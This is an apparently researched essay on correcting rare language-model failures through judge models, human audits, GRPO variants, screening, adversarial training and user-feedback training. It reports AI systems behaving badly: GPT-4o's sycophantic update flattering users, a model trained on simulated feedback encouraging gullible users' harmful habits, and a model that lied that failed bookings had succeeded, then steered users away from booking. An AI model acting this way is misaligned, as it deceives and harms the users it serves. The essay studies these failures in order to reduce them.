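The agents could not copy answers from a larger model. Of the 1,601 methods they proposed, 94% used examples generated from templates, 88% used public datasets and 74% used answers from the model being corrected. Most methods combined several of these sources, and more than half filtered their examples by checking them against rules or checking whether repeated answers agreed. Typical training sets ranged from about 300 examples for social bias to 2,800 for unsupported claims, and methods with larger sets generally did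 not score better. In another experiment, an agent built on Claude Sonnet 5 used about 2,400 examples to correct an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. This closed 65% of the gap on an automated test of all ten failures, compared with 72% for the released model.

These results suggest that a few thousand examples can correct a failure if the developer can grade it automatically and produce it often. Chen and colleagues chose failures that met both conditions. They studied a failure in a model only if the model scored between 0.05 and 0.9 out of 1 on every benchmark for it, which left plenty to correct. The benchmarks had about 200 test cases on average. A benchmark can gather rare prompts in one place, so the approach could suit a model that often mishandles people in crisis, but it is much less suited to rare outputs. The study was first titled *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate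 Alignment Failures*, and the newer title describes its scope better because it refers to well-characterised failures. Chen and colleagues list rare failures as an open problem, because without a benchmark the agents have nothing to improve against.

They checked for side effects with 300 general-knowledge questions, 200 mathematics problems and 200 tests of following instructions. A method failed only if the 95% confidence interval for its score lay entirely below the original model's interval. With so few questions, a drop of up to about 11 to 13 points could pass. Scores for following instructions fell in all ten reported cases, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. Each drop was within the margin of error, but ten drops out of ten are unlikely to be due to chance. The check therefore can't support Anthropic's statement that the fixes worked "without degrading capabilities".

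In longer experiments on two larger models, the agents worked on ten kinds of harmful behaviour at once, and Chen and colleagues also rejected methods that made a model refuse more harmless requests. On the smaller of the two, the best accepted method scored 21.6 on a combined safety measure where 100 is perfect. The best rejected method scored 48.0 but made the model refuse more harmless requests. If the developers had written a rule only about safety, they would have picked the rejected method.

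### When the judge misses the correction

A judge model also has to recognise a good correction. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, tested this on corrections that depended on what a user had said. They planted errors in strong answers to 500 difficult questions, mostly about programming and mathematics. One edit removed the condition from a database command so that it deleted all accounts instead of only inactive ones. A model then revised each faulty answer twice, once with simulated feedback explaining the error and once without. They repeated the test on 1,000 real conversations in which users had complained.

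The researchers then selected the cases in which only the revision made with feedback had fixed the problem. A stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, compared the two revisions without seeing the feedback:

| Source of the problem | Model making the revision | Fixed without feedback | Fixed with feedback | Judge chose the only fixed answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planted error | Gemini 3 Flash | 86% | 96% | 55% |
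| Planted error | Qwen3-8B | 49% | 81% | 81% |
| Real complaint | Gemini 3 Flash | 70% | 89% | 34% |
| Real complaint | Qwen3-8B | 26% | 53% | 54% |

Feedback helped in every setting, but the judge often failed to choose the better answer. Ties count as failures in the last column, so where the judge chose the better answer in 34% of cases, the other 66% may include ties as well as choices of the unfixed answer.

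The judge could usually detect the errors in a direct comparison. When Don-Yehiya and colleagues showed it an original answer next to the version with a planted error, it chose the original in at least 96% of cases. Those two answers were almost identical apart from the error, whereas the two revisions could differ in many ways. Revisions made without feedback had more changes to style and fewer to substance, and the researchers conclude that the judge gave too much weight to style.

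Supporters of written rules can reply that this judge had to decide which answer was better overall, whereas a judge applying a rule checks one specific requirement. The study partly supports them. The researchers told a judge what the user wanted corrected and asked whether the revision had corrected it. On planted errors, its verdicts agreed closely with a human's, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.81 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is complete agreement). On real complaints, kappa was only 0.24, so a specific question does not guarantee a reliable verdict. The weak agreement also makes the 34% and 54% in the table less certain, because both depend on knowing which answers were fixed.

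Writing the specific question also required already knowing about the problem, and in the real conversations that knowledge came from the user's complaint. A developer can turn such a complaint into a rule and apply it to many other cases, but the developer still needs the complaint first. The experiments also involved no training, so they do not measure how much a policy would lose by learning from this judge's choices.

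### Errors that more labels cannot remove

Judge models make both random and systematic errors. Wang and Xiong asked their judge the same yes-or-no questions 100 times, at a setting that let its answers vary, and it gave its more common answer about 83% of the time. Taking the majority of several answers removes most of this variation, as it does with human raters. But if the more common answer is wrong, taking the majority makes the wrong label more consistent.

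The same applies when a judge grades many different answers. Suppose it overrates a certain kind of answer by $b$ points on average, and its remaining errors are independent with variance $\sigma^2$. After it has graded $n$ such answers, the expected squared error of their average score is

$$b^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{n}$$

If the judge overrates replies that warmly agree with a delusion by half a point, and its random errors have a standard deviation of two points, the typical error of the average grade is 0.71 points after 16 grades and still 0.50 after 10,000. Training acts on this error in every such conversation. In the exact solution with a KL penalty of $\beta = 0.1$, an undeserved half-point multiplies the odds of the agreeable reply by $e^{5}$, or about 150.

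Human raters also share biases, but a developer can recruit people with different backgrounds. Copies of one judge model all have the same weaknesses, and a related model may have similar ones. Don-Yehiya and colleagues found evidence of this when Gemini 3 Flash judged pairs of revisions written by the smaller Qwen model. Gemini 3 Flash chose the only revision that fixed the error in 88% of cases where it could have fixed the error without help, but in 72% of cases where it had needed the feedback. Such a judge is less reliable on the errors that a similar policy cannot correct alone. A stronger judge raised accuracy on the smaller model's errors from 68% to 81%, but replacing Gemini 3 Flash with Gemini 3.1 Pro made almost no difference on Gemini 3 Flash's own errors.

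Using several different tests offers some protection against errors in any one of them, but not against errors they all share. Chen and colleagues had one team of agents work with a single benchmark for hidden instructions. The team's best method closed 71% of the gap on that benchmark but only 2% on a second, and it made results worse on a third. In the main experiments, which combined three to five benchmarks for each failure, improvements carried over to unseen tests.

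### What a human audit can repair

A developer can measure a judge's systematic error by having people regrade a random sample. Suppose a judge passes 98% of 10,000 replies to people in crisis, and clinicians regrade 200 of them. They reject 12 replies that the judge passed and accept two that it rejected. The corrected estimate is

$$\text{judge's pass rate} + \text{average (human} - \text{judge)} = 98\% - \frac{12-2}{200} = 93\%$$

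with a 95% confidence interval of about 89% to 97%. The 200 human grades have corrected an average based on 10,000 automatic ones. They have not shown which of the other 9,800 labels are wrong, and those labels would still push training in the wrong direction.

The 12 missed failures may have something in common. If most are warm replies that never question the delusion, the developer can rewrite the rule to mention such replies, have the judge regrade all 10,000 replies, and test the new rule on a fresh sample. A few human judgements can correct thousands of labels this way because the errors share a cause.

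The audit has to include replies the judge passed, since rereading only the rejected ones would find none of the missed failures. Even then, it is unlikely to catch a mistake the judge makes only on rare outputs, because a small random sample seldom contains such outputs.

An audit also cannot find errors that the auditors make too. Don-Yehiya and colleagues gave up on checking their judge's choices by hand because people found it too difficult to compare the long, technical revisions in the study. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) warns that when AI agents carry out safety research, people and agents may overlook the same systematic errors and wrongly conclude that a model is safe. Easier tasks carry the same risk. Bai and colleagues describe earlier work by Anthropic in which crowdworkers rewarded evasive answers to harmful requests, and the model learned to avoid controversial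 questions. If those crowdworkers had audited a judge model that also favoured evasion, they would probably have approved it.

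## Whether training ever meets the rare failure

A judge model can only penalise answers that the model being trained gives. Importance weights and damping have the same limit, because they strengthen or weaken a correction that happens only after a failure is sampled.

### How group-relative training treats a rare failure

The exact solution of KL-penalised training, used earlier, adjusts the probability of every possible response according to its reward. Real training has to approximate this from a sample of responses. Many developers use group relative policy optimization (GRPO), in which the model writes several responses to each prompt and training compares them with one another. Plyusov, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2026), in *F-GRPO*, give the score of response $i$ in a group as

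$$\hat A_i = \frac{R_i - \bar R}{\sigma_R + \epsilon}$$

Here $R_i$ is the response's reward, $\bar R$ is the group's average reward and $\sigma_R$ is the standard deviation of the group's rewards. The tiny constant $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero. Training makes responses with positive scores more likely and responses with negative scores less likely. If all the rewards are equal, every score is zero and the model learns nothing from the group.

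Suppose a model writes a group of eight responses to each prompt, a grader gives 1 to an acceptable response and 0 to a failure, and the model fails once in 1,000 responses. The chance that a group contains no failure is $0.999^8$, or 99.2%, and the model learns nothing about the failure from those groups. Almost all the other groups contain exactly one failure. Subtracting the average reward in such a group (7/8) and dividing by the standard deviation (0.33) gives the failure a score of about −2.6 and each good response about +0.4. If half the group had failed, each failure would have scored −1.

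GRPO has a kind of importance weight built in. A lone failure in a group of $N$ responses gets an advantage of $-\sqrt{N-1}$, which is −5.6 in a group of 32. This extra weight does not make up for the rarity, because a model that fails half the time produces 500 times as many failures as one that fails once in 1,000 responses. If a training run uses 10,000 prompts with eight responses each, a failure with a probability of 1 in 1,000 will appear about 80 times. A failure with a probability of 1 in 100,000 will probably appear once or not at all, with a 45% chance that it never appears.

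A false label affects training as much as a true one. If a judge model wrongly fails one good response in a group of eight, that response also scores −2.6. If the judge flags 1% of good responses, the error rate used earlier, 7.7% of groups contain a false flag and only 0.8% contain a real failure. The 80,000 responses in this run would produce about 880 flags, few enough for an independent second grader to recheck before they affect the model.

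### Rare answers that training leaves out

Larger groups make a rare failure more likely to appear, but they take a lot of compute. A developer would need about 3,000 responses to the same prompt to have a 95% chance of seeing a failure that occurs once in 1,000 responses. Plyusov and colleagues also found that a moderate increase in group size can make a related problem worse.

They studied rare correct solutions to mathematics problems, such as a valid method that the model seldom tries. Let $\mu$ be the probability that a response is correct, and let $\tau$ be the probability that it uses the rare correct method. The chance that a group provides a learning signal but contains no example of the rare method is

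$$(1-\tau)^N - (\mu-\tau)^N - (1-\mu)^N$$

The first term is the chance that no response uses the rare method. The other two terms remove the groups with no learning signal, in which the responses are either all correct or all wrong. Suppose half of all responses are correct and 5% use the rare method:

| Responses per prompt | Chance that the group has a learning signal | Chance that it has a signal but lacks the rare method |
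|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 45% |
| 4 | 88% | 71% |
| 8 | 99% | 66% |
| 16 | almost 100% | 44% |
| 32 | almost 100% | 19% |

Very small groups often leave the model unchanged, and large groups usually include the rare solution. Groups of intermediate size often change the model without including the rare solution. These updates make the common solutions more likely, and because probabilities sum to one, the rare solution can become less likely even as the model gets more answers right. Plyusov and colleagues saw this in a simulation with 128,000 possible responses, 10,000 of them correct. The total probability of a correct response rose at every group size, but at intermediate sizes it became concentrated on a small share of the correct responses.

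Their remedy, called focal weighting, multiplies every score in a group by

$$g = \left(1 - \frac{X}{N}\right)^\gamma$$

where $X$ is the number of correct responses and $\gamma$ is usually 0.5. This weakens updates on prompts that the model already answers well. They trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, and measured how many problems it solved on a single attempt and how many it solved at least once in 256 attempts. The second measure falls when rare solutions disappear. The averages over six mathematics benchmarks were:

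| Training method | Responses per prompt | Solved on one attempt | Solved at least once in 256 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | – | 10.9% | 70.5% |
| GRPO | 2 | 36.2% | 75.0% |
| GRPO | 8 | 37.3% | 64.1% |
| GRPO | 32 | 39.2% | 70.1% |
| GRPO with focal weighting | 8 | 38.6% | 70.3% |
| GRPO with a lower learning rate | 8 | 37.8% | 69.2% |
| GRPO with a KL penalty | 8 | 37.2% | 72.0% |

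Focal weighting with eight responses per prompt matched ordinary GRPO with 32 responses per prompt when models had 256 attempts at each problem. Much of this gain seems to come from limiting how much training changes the model, since a lower learning rate recovered 5.1 of the 6.2 points and a KL penalty did even better. Focal weighting had a clearer advantage on tasks outside mathematics, where it reached 63.3% in 256 attempts, compared with 57.9% for the lower learning rate and 60.0% for the KL penalty. It also improved the 256-attempt results on mathematics in all nine combinations of three models and three training methods, by an average of 3.9 points.

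Applying any of this to rare failures is an inference, and the focal weight would weaken the penalty for them if used unchanged. A group with seven good responses and one failure gets a weight of $(1/8)^{0.5}$, or 0.35, which reduces the failure's score from −2.6 to −0.9. To emphasise rare failures, a developer would have to reverse the formula so that groups with few failures keep most of their influence on training. False flags would then keep most of their influence too, and the model would still learn nothing about a failure from groups that don't contain it.

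The formula for missed solutions applies more directly if failures replace correct answers. Suppose 30% of responses have some fault, usually a minor one such as wordiness, and 1 in 1,000 is dangerous. With eight responses per prompt, 93% of groups provide a learning signal but contain no dangerous response. Training on these groups improves the model's style but gives it no direct evidence about the danger. If a dangerous response appears alongside two wordy ones, and the grader only records pass or fail, all three score −1.3. To separate them, the grader has to give dangerous responses a lower reward.

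A rare failure might fade without ever appearing in training. In the simplified model that Plyusov and colleagues analysed, the same formula applies to all unsampled responses, right or wrong. When most of the sampled responses are good, training can therefore lower the probability of rare failures as well as rare correct solutions. A method that protects rare correct solutions might then protect rare failures too. Plyusov and colleagues tracked rare correct answers, so their results don't show whether harmful ones fade in the same way.

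### When every response fails

Rare prompts can cause the opposite problem. If the model mishandles a certain kind of crisis message 90% of the time, all eight responses will be bad in 43% of groups. GRPO gives every response in those groups a score of zero, although those groups are the clearest evidence of the failure.

Han, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *EBPO*, address this by changing the baseline against which training compares each reward. They replace the group's average with a mixture:

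$$V = (1-S)\,\bar R + S\,\mu_{\text{all}}$$

Here $\mu_{\text{all}}$ is the model's average reward over earlier training, and $S$ comes from the shrinkage formula given earlier. The penalty is larger when the model fails at something it usually does well. Suppose $S$ is 0.2 and 95% of the model's earlier responses were acceptable. If every response in a group fails, the baseline is $0.2 \times 0.95 = 0.19$, and each response gets −0.19 before rescaling. If only 10% of earlier responses had been acceptable, each would get −0.02.

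This would help with rare prompts on which the model often fails, but the penalty doesn't show the model what to do instead. If none of the eight replies to a person in crisis is safe, training makes all eight less likely without making any particular safe reply more likely, so the developer may have to supply a safe reply. EBPO helps even less with rare outputs. When all eight responses are good, each gets a small positive score, which contains no information about a failure that did not occur.

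EBPO also rescales scores by their spread across the whole batch of prompts instead of within each group. In a batch containing only prompts that fail once in 1,000 responses, the spread would be so small that a lone failure would score about −30. A good response mislabelled as a failure would get the same score. A developer could avoid this by mixing in tasks with more varied results or by capping the scores.

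Han and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics problems and averaged its accuracy over five benchmarks. With four responses per prompt, EBPO reached 64.4% and GRPO 58.7%. With eight, EBPO reached 65.5% and GRPO 54.3%. With 32, GRPO was slightly ahead, at 62.9% to 62.4%. EBPO's 11-point lead at eight is hard to interpret because GRPO did worse with eight responses than with four. Differences between training runs may account for part of the lead.

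Most of the gain with four responses also depended on sorting the problems by topic, so that the running average came from similar problems. When Han and colleagues shuffled the topics, EBPO's average score fell to 60.0%, only 1.3 points above GRPO's result on the sorted problems. This supports the earlier advice to pull estimates for rare prompts towards the average for other rare prompts, rather than the average for all prompts.

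F-GRPO and EBPO both used tasks whose answers a program can check. Neither was tested on conversations in which the grader might miss the failure or report one that isn't there.

### Screening responses before people label them

Developers can look for a failure in recorded conversations instead of waiting for it to appear in a random group, then put it in a preference pair beside a better response. Direct preference optimization can train on that pair even if the current model never gives the bad answer during training. The difficulty is finding such failures without labelling every conversation.

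If a failure occurs once in 1,000 responses, a developer who labels 100 random responses will find 0.1 failures on average, and nine times out of ten will find none. Suppose a screener that takes little compute, such as a small classifier, flags 1% of responses and catches 80% of the failures. Out of 100,000 responses, it flags 1,000, of which 80 are failures. A developer who labels 100 of the flagged responses will find about eight failures, 80 times as many as with random responses.

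Those labels do not represent ordinary traffic. If the developer also labels 100 of the 99,000 unflagged responses, failures will make up about 4% of the 200 labels but only 0.1% of all responses. A reward model trained on the unweighted labels may greatly overestimate how often failures occur. Inverse-probability weights correct the proportions by counting each labelled response from the flagged set as 10 responses and each from the unflagged set as 990.

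These weights can distort training. If a rater wrongly marks one good unflagged response as a failure, that label gets a weight of 990, while the eight real failures together get 80. The developer should have someone else check any failure reported in the unflagged set, and should use much less extreme weights in training than in estimates of how common the failure is.

Some unflagged responses still need labels because the screener missed 20 failures, which may have something in common. A screener that looks for direct advice to stop taking medication might pass a reply that praises a user for having stopped. If the developer labels only flagged responses and retrains the screener on them, it may keep missing the same kind of failure. However, labelling 100 random unflagged responses would find only 0.02 of these failures on average. It would be better to use most of those labels on responses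 picked by another method, such as user complaints or a second screener that works differently. A small random sample should remain, since every search method may have blind spots.

### Choosing which prompts to test again

A screener can also help a developer decide where to generate more responses. *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (Broadwater and Broadwater, 2026) tested this with 5,694 prompts from AIRBench, a collection of safety tests. Two small open models answered each prompt 5 times and then, in a separate run, 150 times. A judge model marked each answer as safe or unsafe.

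For Qwen 2.5 7B, the share of unsafe answers was almost the same in the short run (7.50%) and the long run (7.54%). But the number of prompts with at least one unsafe answer doubled, from 771 to 1,554, which a developer who watched only the average would have missed. Of the 4,923 prompts with no unsafe answer in the short run, 790 had at least one in the long run. For Gemma 3n E4B, which gave unsafe answers 0.63% of the time, the number of prompts with at least one unsafe answer rose from 84 to 290.

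Broadwater and Broadwater then trained a statistical model on the short run to predict which apparently safe prompts would fail later. The model used the prompts' wording and meaning and had no access to the long run. Testing the 10% of those prompts that it ranked riskiest found 25.4% of the hidden failures for Qwen and 18.7% for Gemma, compared with an expected 10% for a random choice. A much simpler rule, which ranked each prompt by how many of the 20 most similar prompts had already failed, did nearly as well, finding about 23% for Qwen and 18% for Gemma.

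A developer could use such a ranking to give risky prompts larger groups in training, though Broadwater and Broadwater studied only evaluation. The ranking would still leave most hidden failures outside the top 10%. Some of the hidden failures may also be mistakes by the judge, because a single unsafe mark among 150 answers was enough to count a prompt as failing. In a check of 200 answers, the judge agreed with one of the researchers 80% of the time, and about a fifth of its unsafe marks were wrong. Even with 150 answers, a test would catch a failure that occurs once in 1,000 answers only 14% of the time.

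### Letting a model choose what people label

In active learning, unlike with a fixed screener, a model chooses the next examples for people to label, learns from their answers and chooses again. *Gandalf the Red* (2025), a study of attacks on language models, used this approach because some kinds of attack were too rare for random labelling to be efficient. The researchers labelled a few random prompts, trained a simple classifier on them, and then repeatedly labelled the prompt the classifier was least certain about. They used 100 to 200 labels for each kind of attack. For the rarest kinds, they sometimes began by searching for prompts similar in meaning to a chosen example. A developer with a single complaint could start the same way, using the complaint as the search text.

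*FailureSpot* (2026), a method for detecting when robots fail, also sends the most uncertain cases to human labellers. It measures uncertainty by the entropy of the predicted failure probability $p$:

$$H(p) = -p\log p - (1-p)\log(1-p)$$

With natural logarithms, this is 0.69 when $p$ is 50% and 0.06 when $p$ is 1%. The rule works well for borderline cases but badly for failures that the detector confidently passes, because it ranks them near the bottom of the list. If a judge model gives a warm but dangerous reply a 1% chance of being bad, a developer who labels only uncertain cases may never send that reply to a person.

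In *When Self-Belief Misleads*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) chose labels according to how much each would change the training update. They began with a method that trains a model on mathematics problems without known answers by treating its most common answer as correct. Accuracy rose at first and then collapsed, because training reinforced wrong majority answers, which made later majorities less accurate. When the researchers removed the wrong labels, training remained stable.

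They measured the value of a label by the distance between two sets of GRPO scores, one calculated from the true answer ($A$) and one from the majority answer ($\tilde A$):

$$s = \lVert A - \tilde A \rVert_2$$

Suppose five of eight responses agree on an answer. If that answer is right, the distance is zero and a human label would change nothing. If all eight responses are wrong, the distance is 2.8. If the majority is wrong and one of the other three is right, the distance is 4.9, because training on the majority label penalises the only response it should have reinforced.

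Nobody can calculate this distance without knowing the true answer, so Wang and colleagues trained small classifiers to predict it from signals such as the responses' length and agreement. They obtained true answers for the prompts with the largest predicted distance. For the other prompts, they used the majority answer where it seemed reliable, giving it less weight the less reliable it seemed, and dropped the rest. With true answers for 20% of the prompts, this method did better than training on majority answers alone and came much closer to the results of training with every true answer. In an earlier comparison, training still collapsed when the researchers chose which prompts to label at random or by how the responses were distributed.

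If a judge passes all eight responses but one is harmful, GRPO gives every response a score of zero when it should have given the harmful one −2.6. By the same measure, the distance between the assigned and correct scores is 2.8, so a human label would be valuable. But a classifier would have to predict this before anyone had labelled the response, and eight fluent replies to a person in crisis have no majority answer to compare them with. Wang and colleagues also tested only mathematics and logic tasks. Labelling 20% of 10,000 prompts would take 2,000 labels, far more than most developers could get from clinicians.

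### Searching for failures on purpose

Adversarial search creates new cases instead of sorting through existing ones, as screening and active learning do. Christiano, who had argued for training on catastrophes found by an adversary, proposed an early test of the idea to Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022) reports the results. A language model continued short stories, and a classifier blocked any sentence it classified as introducing an injury to a character. The researchers treated every injury the classifier missed as a catastrophe.

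The researchers first trained the classifier on 166,210 labelled passages. They chose story openings likely to lead to injuries and gave the injurious examples extra weight by repeating them up to five times. Contractors then wrote injurious passages that the classifier missed, and GPT-3 paraphrased them. In the last round, contractors used a tool that highlighted the words that most influenced the classifier and suggested replacements. The researchers added the new examples to the training data after each round.

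The search became harder, as they had hoped. Contractors using the tool took 26 minutes on average to find a new failure, up from 13 with the original classifier. Without the tool, the time rose from 20 minutes to 44. But the classifier did no better on ordinary examples. In 100,033 new passages, of which 2,447 contained an injury, the original version missed two injuries and the later versions missed two or three.

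The training may still have made ordinary failures rarer. Two misses in 2,447 are compatible with a true miss rate anywhere from about 0.01% to 0.3%, so even a large improvement could have gone unnoticed. The study is good evidence that training on adversarial examples protects against similar attacks, but it doesn't show whether such training also reduces the failures users encounter by chance. Much of the reliability also came from a very strict threshold, which blocked about a quarter of harmless passages. The story generator could write another sentence when one was blocked, but a chatbot that refused a quarter of harmless requests would be of little use.

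Ziegler and colleagues also found that contractors tended to submit borderline injuries, while researchers using the same tool produced more blatant ones. What the classifier learns therefore depends partly on how people search for failures. A developer concerned about severe failures should reward searchers for severity, not just for any failure that gets past the judge.

Failures found this way also have no known probability of selection. A developer can weight a screened response to reflect its share of traffic, but cannot do this for a passage that someone spent 26 minutes constructing. Such a passage can serve as a training example or a starting point for searching real conversations, but it does not show how common the failure is.

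### An experiment that could settle the question

A direct test would start with an unwanted trait whose frequency researchers already know. Xun and colleagues generated 50 million answers to each prompt with a small model, and those answers provide such traits. Researchers could pick one that appears in 1 of every 10,000 answers, such as a particular profanity, and train many copies of the model, rewarding helpfulness and penalising the trait. If each copy were trained on 10,000 of its own graded answers, about 37% of the copies would never produce the trait during training. Researchers could then compare how often it appeared after training in the copies that had produced it and in those that had not. Detecting a fall from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 20,000 would take roughly 500,000 answers from each copy, a small fraction of what Xun and colleagues generated.

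If the trait became equally rare in both sets of runs, training could suppress some rare failures without sampling them, and finding examples would be less urgent. If it declined only in the runs that had sampled it, developers would need to collect failures before choosing weights or damping. Further runs could compare random prompts, screened prompts and adversarial examples, using the same number of graded responses for each. They could also wrongly flag 1% of good responses to test how much damping each method needs.

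The result might not carry over from a profanity to dangerous advice, because a text search cannot detect dangerous advice and such advice may have more in common with the model's ordinary answers. Companies could help show whether it does by publishing, for a few severe failures, how many confirmed examples appeared in a training run and how often the model failed before and after the run.

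## What happens when models are trained on user feedback

Even when a rare failure appears in training, the user who rated it may have liked it. Someone who believes their neighbours are spying on them may well give a thumbs-up to a reply that agrees. Better weighting can compensate for such ratings if they are scattered exceptions, but not if they are consistently biased in one direction.

### ChatGPT's sycophantic update

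On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that made the model noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. A week later, OpenAI explained that the update had combined several changes, including changes to memory, fresher data and an extra reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that these changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. It adds that user feedback sometimes favours agreeable answers and so "likely" amplified the shift. OpenAI calls this an early assessment and describes no test with the thumbs reward removed, so outsiders cannot tell how much the ratings contributed.

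Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but together such changes can make a model favour agreeable replies over candid ones. Suppose the main reward scores a candid reply one point above an agreeable one, and each of two changes cuts that lead by 0.6 points. If the KL penalty is $\beta = 0.1$ and the model starts out equally likely to give either reply, either change alone leaves a lead of 0.4, and the trained model gives the candid reply 55 times as often as the agreeable one. With both changes, the lead is −0.2, and the model gives the agreeable reply seven times as often as the candid one.

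Before the launch, OpenAI's automated evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they did not explicitly name sycophancy, and some worried more about tone and style. OpenAI had no pre-launch test for sycophancy, and it released the update because of the positive signals from users. Two days after completing the release, it concluded that the model was misbehaving. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the old version the next day.

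In this case, a few testers' vague judgements were right, while a much larger number of user ratings were misleading. But a single case can't show how often testers' unease is justified, and companies have little reason to publish accounts of updates that testers disliked but that caused no trouble.

Even unreliable doubts from the testers could have justified a delay. If a bad launch does nine times as much harm as a needless delay, the decision rule given earlier favours delay whenever the chance of a serious problem is above 10%. OpenAI could have used the time to compare the two versions on prompts from users who were upset or mistaken. It has since committed to blocking launches based on qualitative evidence, even when A/B tests look good.

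### Hearts and thumbs at Meta

Meta's work on heart reactions gives a cleaner comparison, because the models differed only in the weight on a predicted heart reaction. Han and colleagues trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model with that weight set to 0, 0.1 or 0.3, and all three had a weight of 0.7 on helpfulness and 0.3 on safety. The team then randomly assigned users to a version and collected at least a million prompts for each.

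Heart reactions rose by 9.7% at the lower weight and by 28% at the higher one. The models also became more "positive and bubbly", and strong optimisation produced repetitive endings such as "Bye! Sending Love!", probably because people often use a heart to close a conversation. Helpfulness and safety scores both fell, although the paper's introduction describes them as maintained. Safety fell by a similar amount at both weights, while helpfulness fell further at the higher one.

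The predictor was good at estimating what users would like. Across ten earlier models that Meta had not trained to earn heart reactions, its average score had a correlation of 0.95 with the actual change in those reactions. But a predictor that measures popularity well can still be a poor training target. This one sometimes gave correct refusals low scores because people rarely reward a refusal, and filtering the training data barely reduced the problem. Han and colleagues relied on the separate safety reward to compensate. For rare and dangerous requests, the right answer may therefore be one that users consistently rate badly.

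Another Meta team came to distrust thumbs as a direct reward. Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *CharacterFlywheel*, describe 15 successive versions of the model behind Meta's AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. They found four biases in the ratings:

- Users often skip a clarifying question and rate the final answer, so a model trained on thumbs learns to write at length when it should ask.
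- Thumbs-up cluster at the end of conversations, where compliments and goodbyes are common, and this rewards flattery.
- The ratio of thumbs-up to thumbs-down differs between uses such as romantic role-play and image generation, so a reward model can predict ratings by recognising the use without judging the answer.
- Reward models respond too much to the user's mood in earlier turns and too little to the quality of the last reply.

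Comparing only answers from the same use case would stop the model from using topics as a shortcut. Correcting for response rates, as described earlier, would not remove the reward for flattery.

The twelfth version, V12, showed that hard optimisation can raise a reward model's scores while reducing user engagement. A reward model trained on users' conversations scored V12's answers above its predecessor's 70.7% of the time, well above the usual 50% to 65%. A reward model trained on internal conversations scored them higher only 43.7% of the time. Among real users, the number who engaged hardly changed, but they engaged 2.9% less. Nie and colleagues attribute the failure to overfitting, in which training pushed V12 towards answers that the reward model could not score reliably. They don't say that thumbs ratings caused it. They now aim for a win rate of about 60% and treat anything above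 65%, or a wide gap between the two reward models' win rates, as a warning.

After V12, the developers kept user signals out of the reinforcement-learning reward and used them only to help rank candidate answers. The model writes several answers to a prompt, and the developers fine-tune it on the one with the highest score. This limits the damage a biased score can do. Picking the best of four makes any particular answer at most four times as likely, however inflated its score. In the earlier example of reinforcement learning, the odds rose 150-fold. But the limit applies to a single round, so after five rounds of picking and retraining, an answer could be $4^5$, or 1,024, times as likely.

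Random disagreement among raters did far less harm than these biases. Nie and colleagues had three people judge each pair of answers, then trained one reward model on a randomly chosen label per pair and another only on unanimous labels. On pairs where all three people agreed, the first model was 71.0% accurate and the second 70.9%, up from a starting point of 66.8%. The study measured how engaging an answer was, and Nie and colleagues caution that factual tasks may need stricter agreement.

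Seven of the eight versions the team released after the public launch increased engagement, so the process worked by that measure. But engagement would also rise if a character kept someone talking by confirming their delusion. Not every drift in behaviour comes from ratings, either. When the team hid emojis from the reward model, the average number per answer still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 during training, because the model copied the style of earlier turns. OpenAI was therefore right to be cautious about blaming thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings alone.

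### How training can create a rare failure

In these company trials, harm would have to be fairly widespread to show up in the averages. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) showed in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* that training can also produce harm confined to a small group. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that already had safety training, on feedback from simulated users. In their therapy setting, another language model played a user describing a problem such as gambling or drug use, and rated the reply from 1 to 10. In each round, the researchers labelled the best-rated sixteenth of conversations thumbs-up and the worst-rated sixteenth thumbs-down. They then trained on these labels with KTO, a method that needs only examples marked good or bad, not preference pairs.

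Some of the simulated users were "gameable", meaning they gave high ratings to replies that encouraged their harmful habit. Their profiles, which the model could read, described them as gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to encourage those users' habits while giving everyone else proper advice. Before training, it had behaved well with both groups.

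The way the researchers chose examples may help explain why so few users had such an effect. Gameable users took part in 2% of conversations, but only the 6.25% of conversations with the highest ratings became positive examples. If gameable users gave the highest ratings, they could have supplied as much as 32% of those examples. That would be 16 times their share of conversations, giving these users an unintended importance weight of 16.

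The model learned to treat gameable users differently even when it was not told who was gullible. In a variant where half the users were gameable, the two groups' profiles differed only in whether the user liked red or blue, and the model learned to treat the groups differently even faster. In another variant, the profiles and opening messages did not distinguish the groups, so the model had to rely on the rest of the conversation. It behaved harmfully with 75% of the gameable users and 20% of the others.

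Collecting more ratings would not reveal such a failure, because the people it harms report it as a success. Giving this group's ratings extra weight would make the failure worse. Shrinkage would probably help, because it would pull the group's ratings towards those of other users, who disliked the same encouragement, and so reduce the reward for it. The usual risk is that shrinkage can also discount a small group's genuine complaint.

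Williams and colleagues tried two main remedies. The first was to mix ordinary safety data into the training. Even when this made up 75% of the training data, the harmful behaviour fell only slightly, although the model's scores on public tests for sycophancy and toxicity improved. Those tests had already shown no difference between the trained model and the original when 2% of users were gameable.

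They then had a judge model, GPT-4o-mini, remove conversations it considered harmful before each round of training. This often reduced the harm, but none of the four versions they tried was clearly best. In the therapy setting, the judge removed most of the blatant cases, but the model still learned to encourage harmful habits from the borderline ones that remained. In another setting, a booking tool always failed with an error that users couldn't see. Without the judge, the model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded. With the judge, it stopped lying but learned to talk users out of booking, for instance by casting doubt on the trip. This happened even though the judge had access to the tool's errors and explicit instructions that hiding them was deceptive. A rule against one failure can still let the model learn a subtler one that earns the same reward.

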